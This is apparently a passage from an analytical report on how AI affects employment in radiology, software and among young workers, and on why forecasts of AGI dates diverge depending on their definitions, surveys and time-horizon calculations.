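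Using both a radiologist and a machine can improve accuracy, but it saves less time than using the machine alone. Radiologists misread an estimated 3 to 5% of scans. If a radiologist misread 4% and a machine 2%, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about one scan in 1,250. To get the full benefit, the radiologist would have to read every scan before looking at the machine's answer, so the hospital would save no reading time.

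AI has also created work. Palazón says it causes more work than it saves, because its false alarms lead to further tests. On a chest X-ray, for example, it may mistake a nipple for a tumour. José Luis del Cura, a former president of the Spanish society of radiologists, says AI tools have often increased the demand for radiologists' reports.

American payment rules make it hard to tell whether AI could read scans without radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the two large public insurance programmes, pay for reading a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. They would not pay a hospital that let a machine work alone, even if the machine made fewer mistakes. In Europe, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems can't explain why radiologists have kept their jobs so far, because in July 2026 the EU postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law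 Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties include effective human supervision, and a radiologist quoted by Xataka says this requirement forbids replacing radiologists with AI.

Radiology is therefore strong evidence that a machine can match people at a job's best-known task without reducing employment, but it is weaker evidence about other occupations. Demand for scans would have risen even without AI, because Americans have grown older and more of them have insurance. Translators and call-centre workers have no payment rule to protect them, and their customers may not want several times as much of their work.

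The shortage extends to the technologists who operate the scanners. In the commentary *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones (2026) and Patrick O'Donnell estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has 2,920 technologists and needs about 600 more. They fear that AI is taking over the routine work through which beginners learn an occupation. Their figures only show a shortage of trained staff, but payroll data on young workers provide a test of this fear.

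### More code than software

The gap between tasks and finished products is easier to observe in programming, because it has no payment rule like Medicare's and programmers adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) also reports no corresponding rise in downloads.

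Amdahl's law explains only part of this. It explains why releases grow less than coding speed when programmers still test, plan and coordinate as slowly as before. But if each release needs a fixed amount of code, the total amount of code can't grow faster than the number of releases. Based on the largest rise in activity, programmers did more than twice as much coding for each release (2.8 ÷ 1.3). They may have written longer code than necessary, started projects they never finished, or put more into each release.

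The download figures make it less likely that users got much more from each release, but they don't rule it out. People have limited time to try new programs, and a better version of a program they already use may not lead to many new downloads. The two percentages are also not perfectly comparable, since "up to 180%" is the top of a range.

The increase was even larger at Anthropic, where contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding, and her research always needs code and other work in the same proportion. If coding then took no time, she could spend all her time on the other work and produce at most twice as much research,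 and therefore twice as much code.

An eightfold rise is far above that limit. Either the other work never held researchers back that much, perhaps because they can run more experiments instead of thinking longer about each one, or much of the extra code is worth less. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, as Kwa assumes, every model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The results of Demirer, Musolff and Yang give reason to doubt this assumption, although the programmers they studied did not work at Anthropic. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with his conclusion.

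### METR's study of Anthropic

For an investigation from mid-August to late October, METR had access to Anthropic's internal test results, training data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff. The Indian Express reports that staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, those using Claude Mythos 5 had said about six times.

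METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

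The two figures can both be right. If staff do 55% of the work that determines progress 12 times faster, and the other 45% takes as long as before, the whole goes about twice as fast. Further improvements may also be harder to find than earlier ones, so that doubling the pace takes more than twice as much research. However, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the twelvefold figure came from informal polls on the company's chat system, which METR regarded as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into answering them.

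People who know how wrong such estimates can be tend to give lower ones. In the survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR thinks this may be because they remembered its earlier finding that programmers who felt faster were in fact slower.

Toby Ord thinks the test scores show less acceleration. In a podcast episode for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez explains his argument that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. Without that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR did not rely mainly on the scores. That describes METR's reasoning fairly, but Anthropic removed most of the other evidence from the public version.

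Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration therefore rests largely on its own judgement. METR was able to rule out one other explanation, that Anthropic had started adding computing power for training at a faster rate.

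Anthropic has since supported the main finding. In August it said it had not reached the threshold it had set itself, which is two years of progress in one year. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing for a stock-market listing that it had reached it, based partly on what it expects from its next models. Anthropic has a reason to advertise fast progress when it is selling shares, but crossing the threshold also commits it to costly security measures.

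METR cautions that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The doubling also does not show that AI can replace Anthropic's researchers, because the company achieved it while still employing them.

### Firms and young workers

Outside the AI companies, most American firms still report that they don't use AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to August 2026 figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. At half a percentage point a month, the share would take almost five more years to reach 50%.

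This figure measures how many firms have started using AI, so it is a poor measure of how much work AI does. A firm where one person drafts letters with a chatbot counts as much as one that has automated its whole accounts department. Small firms also outnumber large ones, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI could be much higher.

The best-known employment data come from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, who compared young workers to canaries in a coal mine because they might show the effects of AI first. They use payroll records, which show changes sooner and in more detail than most surveys. In August 2025, they first reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 13% below that of their peers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, their August 2026 update, puts the gap at 19%.

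A gap of 19% among young workers is compatible with "no widespread displacement". If a tenth of the people in an occupation are under 26, that gap means about 2% fewer jobs in the occupation as a whole. The pattern also fits the idea that AI takes over some tasks but not whole jobs. Beginners do more of the work that can be written down as instructions, while experienced workers know the clients, check the results and take responsibility.

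AI may be only part of the cause, or not a cause at all. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. Because programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI, those cuts could look like an effect of AI. Young programmers' employment began to fall around the end of 2022, when language models could do very little programming on their own, which fits this explanation. Employers may also have stopped hiring beginners before AI could do their work, because they expected it to improve.

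Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firm to account for anything that affects the whole firm equally. This accounts for expensive borrowing if it leads a firm to cut all its staff equally, but not if the firm cuts junior programmers first. They also found that the falls were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace work rather than to assist with it, which interest rates don't easily explain. AI is probably part of the cause, but the 19% is too large an estimate of its effect if other causes account for some of the gap.

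Losing beginners could matter more later than it does now. A firm that hires no junior staff in 2026 will have fewer experienced people in 2036. Even staff who are hired may learn less from one another. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a study in which Anthropic's engineers said they often asked Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague.

### A system that learns the whole job

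The reasons AI hasn't replaced workers could disappear at about the same time. A system that learned a job as a person does would pick up the remaining tasks, need fewer explanations each month and get better at noticing its own mistakes. Its employer would check less of its work as its record improved, just as employers do with new employees. It could also learn any new work that appeared when the service became cheaper.

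Employment might then change very little for years and fall quickly at the end. In the table of speeds, raising the share of work that takes no time from 50% to 80% lets one person do the work of five instead of two. Raising it from 95% to 99% lets one person do the work of 100 instead of 20, and at 100% the employer needs nobody. Small gains in reliability have a similar effect. If an agent's success rate on each step of a twenty-step task rises from 95% to 99.5%, it goes from failing most of its tasks to completing 90% of them.

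Cash machines took over one of the bank teller's tasks, but the number of tellers in America did not fall for decades, an example the economist James Bessen made famous. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The number of tellers fell later, when customers began banking on their phones and no longer had most of their reasons to visit a branch.

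Liability is the weakest point in this argument. Even if a system learned to do everything a radiologist does, Medicare would not pay for its readings until the government changed the rule, and professional bodies would have good reason to resist that change. But most office workers don't need a licence, and a rule that added hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to the cost of each position would also attract opponents.

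The argument also assumes that one ability, learning on the job, would remove most of the other obstacles. Developers might instead solve them one at a time over many years, with better memory coming first and reliable checking much later. Employment would then fall gradually in one occupation after another, and people would have more time to find other work.

### Early signs

Several things would look different if a system could learn whole jobs, and some of them would appear before employment changed much:

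| What to watch | AI spreading slowly as a tool | A system that learns whole jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent explaining and checking | Stays about the same for each task | Falls the longer the system works for an employer |
| Work that people hand over completely | Grows one kind of task at a time | Grows across most of a job, including tasks the developer never trained it for |
| Finished products | Grow much less than activity on single tasks | Begin to catch up with it |
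| Who loses work | Mainly beginners | Experienced workers too |
| Who answers for mistakes | The person who signs | Developers or insurers, for a price |

On the available evidence, most of these still look like the slow case. Anthropic's engineers said in August 2025 that they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their tasks. By August 2026, according to Rodriguez, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work end to end, under supervision. The two figures measure different things, so they don't give a rate of growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd mentions a possible early exception. In an internal survey of 18 researchers, one thought that Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. It would be much better evidence if most of the 18 came to agree and the company stopped hiring for the position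 without getting less done.

The time people spend explaining and checking is probably the most useful of these signs, because it is direct evidence of whether a system learns at work, and an employer can measure it within months. A company could keep a system in the same position for half a year and record how many minutes its manager spends explaining and checking each task. If she spends as long in the sixth month as in the first, the system hasn't learned the job, though it may still be an excellent tool.

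Pay is much less useful. As AI takes over more of a job, each remaining hour of human work yields more finished work, so employers can afford to pay more for it. In the first table, the worker's hour produces 3.6 times as much when AI speeds up 80% of her job and 9.2 times as much at 99%. Her pay could therefore keep rising until shortly before AI learned the last 1%, so radiologists' 9% raise is compatible with both slow diffusion and sudden replacement.

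## How the choice of definition changes the forecast date

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Two months earlier, AI Impacts had published a survey in which AI researchers' median date for automating every occupation was 2098. The two groups disagree about the pace of AI, but they also dated different events, since the survey's question includes roofers and nurses. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists several meanings of AI "timelines", including the time until a system has particular abilities and the time until AI affects the physical world.

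### What each forecast dates

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two well-known questions with test-based definitions of AGI. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a Turing test, work out what pronouns refer to in ambiguous sentences, match a good student on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen. To count as the "first general AI system", a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who try to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming.

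The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, uses a demanding work-based definition, under which AI must do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions.

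The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach several milestones within AI companies. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an *automated coder* as an AI that a company would rather keep using for software engineering than keep its human software engineers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) turns to two stronger milestones, a "superhuman AI researcher" and an AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks.

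| Forecast | What has to happen | Latest median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests, all on a computer | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
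| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Futures Project, automated coder | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026) |
| Lifland and colleagues, superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | 2027 |
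| Lifland and colleagues, top-expert AI | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, all occupations | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

The Metaculus dates are from July 2026, when each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. The model car requirement probably accounts for part of the four-year gap between the dates, because robots have improved more slowly than language models. A technicality may also delay the earlier date. The system's training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more. The date could therefore depend on whether a developer chooses to build a system that follows this rule.

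The Forecasting Research Institute's dates would be later without the condition attached to them. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the 2050 date assumes that they will. A forecaster who held both views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so her median date without the condition would be later than 2050.

The AI Futures Project's milestones are easier to reach than they sound, because they compare a company that has only AI with one that has only people. Suppose a company's engineers would finish 100 projects a year without AI, its AI systems would finish 120 without engineers, and together they finish 300. If the company had to give up one, it would give up the engineers, so it has reached the automated coder milestone. But without the engineers it would finish 180 fewer projects a year, so it has a strong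 reason to keep them.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts asks some of its respondents when unaided machines will be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It asks others about the full automation of labour, meaning that "machines could be built" to do the work of any occupation better than people and at a lower cost. The medians for the two questions are decades apart:

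| Survey taken in | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 | About 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first two rows come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The last row comes from the edition of the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap has narrowed by almost half in two years, but it still spans decades.

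Under the survey's own definitions, there should be almost no gap. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. If anything, occupations should come first, because "every task" includes tasks that belong to no occupation. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers. But both groups came from the same pool of researchers, and chance differences between groups this large are unlikely to produce a half-century gap three times.

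Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the two forecasts, but they point out that the two sets of questions differ in more than the definition. Only the HLMI version tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The other version first asks about particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and has respondents name an occupation that will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such an occupation first probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs.

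The 2023 answers fit this explanation fairly well. Respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037, a gap of only ten years, compared with 69 years at 50%. The two groups differed much less about how soon machines might succeed than about how long the last obstacles might delay them.

Alternatively, respondents may think of a task as a single piece of work, such as translating a letter, and an occupation as everything a translator has to manage. If so, 2042 is too early for the survey's definition, because "every task" includes deciding which letters matter and dealing with the client. People who quote 2042 as the date when machines will be able to replace all workers would then be relying on answers to an easier question.

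The survey's wording contradicts another possible explanation, slow adoption, because it requires only that someone could build the machines. Respondents were told to judge feasibility, though they may have had adoption in mind anyway. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. They also note that asking about the same definition in different ways can move the date by ten to fifteen years. For example, a survey can ask for the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving, or for the chance that it arrives by a given year.

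Even the meaning of HLMI has changed. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than workers do, as the AI Impacts definition requires. Their respondents gave a median between 2040 and 2050, about the same as the latest AI Impacts date. Researchers had therefore come to expect considerably more by the same date, although the dates alone suggest that expectations hardly moved in a decade.

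The 2024 survey was also out of date when it was published, because respondents answered in December 2024, before GPT-5 and long before GPT-6 Astra. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and the survey probably under-represented staff at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less. Its dates are therefore a poor guide to what researchers believed in late 2026, but neither its age nor its sample explains why the dates for tasks and occupations differ.

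### From a time horizon to a date

Time horizons seem to offer a way to date AGI without asking anyone's opinion. The calculation needs a starting horizon, a required horizon and a doubling time:

months = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ starting horizon)

Suppose a system could do a person's job once its horizon reached a work year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from Astra's work week of 40 hours, the horizon has to grow 50-fold, which takes 5.6 doublings. That is 20 months at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or 40 months at the older pace of seven. Starting instead from 16 minutes, Ramez Naam's estimate for reliable work inside OpenAI, it takes 12.9 doublings. Counting from November 2026, the dates are:

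| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1 work year | 5.6 | 20 months (July 2028) | 40 months (March 2030) |
| 40 hours | 3 work years | 7.2 | 26 months (January 2029) | 51 months (February 2031) |
| 16 minutes | 1 work year | 12.9 | 46 months (September 2030) | 90 months (May 2034) |
| 16 minutes | 3 work years | 14.5 | 52 months (March 2031) | 101 months (April 2035) |

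The starting points also use different success rates. The 40-hour horizon is for 50% and the 16-minute one for 80%, so the later dates are for a system that fails much less often.

Of the three inputs, the doubling time matters most because it multiplies the whole wait. An error of a factor of two in the doubling time doubles or halves the wait, while the same error in either horizon changes it by one doubling time. The choice of starting horizon also matters a great deal, but only because the two candidates differ 150-fold. At the faster pace, choosing 16 minutes adds 26 months, while tripling the required horizon adds about six.

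The doubling time for reliable real work is also the input forecasters know least about. OpenAI's success rates from March and October suggest a doubling time of very roughly 19 months at 80% success. At that pace, the 12.9 doublings would take about twenty years, giving a date of 2047. The data behind the 19 months are weak, but they show how much a forecast depends on assuming that AI improves as fast at real work as at METR's tasks.

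Doublings may also get faster. If each took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, the 12.9 doublings would take 27 months instead of 46. However many more followed, the total would never exceed 36 months (3.6 ÷ 0.1). The required horizon would then hardly affect the date, since even an infinite one would be only three years away. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's forecast from August, notes that people strongly disagree about how much the trend will speed up like this.

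Measuring the required horizon for a job would require watching AI systems take over that job and recording the horizon at which they first managed it. Without such a record, a forecaster has to judge how much the job resembles one very long task. Most of an engineer's assignments last hours or days, which suggests that a short horizon might be enough, but she also remembers why her team rejected a design two years ago, which suggests a long one. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, cut his requirement for an automated coder from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that brings the forecast date forward by almost six months with no change in AI systems.

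The August update says it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Its preferred method starts from *uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2. He assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

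This makes the forecast date depend less on the final threshold. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months. But the starting figure is uncertain because it comes partly from engineers' own estimates. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, a figure from METR's trial with developers, as something like a lower bound. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives 44 months.

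These calculations estimate when a company will have a system with a certain ability, not when others will adopt it. A hospital, for example, may still need a licensed doctor's signature long afterwards. The AI Futures Project also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that paused AI training could delay the milestone itself without proving the forecast wrong.

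### What a shared definition would leave

Differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts, because forecasters also disagree about when similar events will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and the AI Futures Project both dated AI that can do non-physical work better than people. The AI Futures Project set the higher standard, comparing AI with top experts rather than people at the 90th percentile. It still gave about even odds before 2028, more than twenty years before the median date from the institute's experts.

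The questions still differ in two ways. The experts had to consider every mainly non-physical occupation, so one that is hard to automate could delay their date, whereas the AI Futures Project requires only "virtually all" tasks and assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. The experts also answered in the spring, before METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic, which changed some forecasts a great deal. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 without changing the milestone. But even his previous forecast was far earlier than 2050, so most of the gap is probably a real disagreement about the future.

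Much of that disagreement concerns whether AI will speed up its own development. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI might come to improve itself but disagreed about when, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

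The definition of AGI matters less if AI rapidly improves itself. If a superhuman AI researcher quickly builds a system that can do all office work, the two milestones will be close together, as they are in the November forecast. If AI speeds up research only a little, many years could separate a system that writes all of a company's code from one that can do an accountant's job. Someone who expects slow progress therefore needs to know exactly which event a forecast refers to.

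People also disagree when they use the same evidence and milestone. In November, Lifland and colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Zvi read the same METR report and put the chance a little under 50%. The difference is small, and both would make much the same plans.

Surveys with a single wording show wider differences. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked a small sample of 103 AI researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. Some of this disagreement may still be about words, because "a wide range" could mean ten tasks or ten thousand.

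Anthropic put the same questions to its own staff and to American adults in August. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the staff thought AI could take on at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with only 5% of American workers. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. The gap partly reflects different jobs, since an engineer's work is easier for a language model than a plumber's. The question about an AI discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030 gives a better comparison because it doesn't depend on the respondent's job, and 91% of staff expected such a discovery, compared with 39% of adults. Staff know more about the company's models, but they also work for a company whose value depends on rapid progress.

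Forecasters' past accuracy doesn't yet show whose AGI dates deserve more trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group predicted the events of 2025 slightly more accurately, but the difference could be due to chance. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they expect different things to happen after the scores rise.
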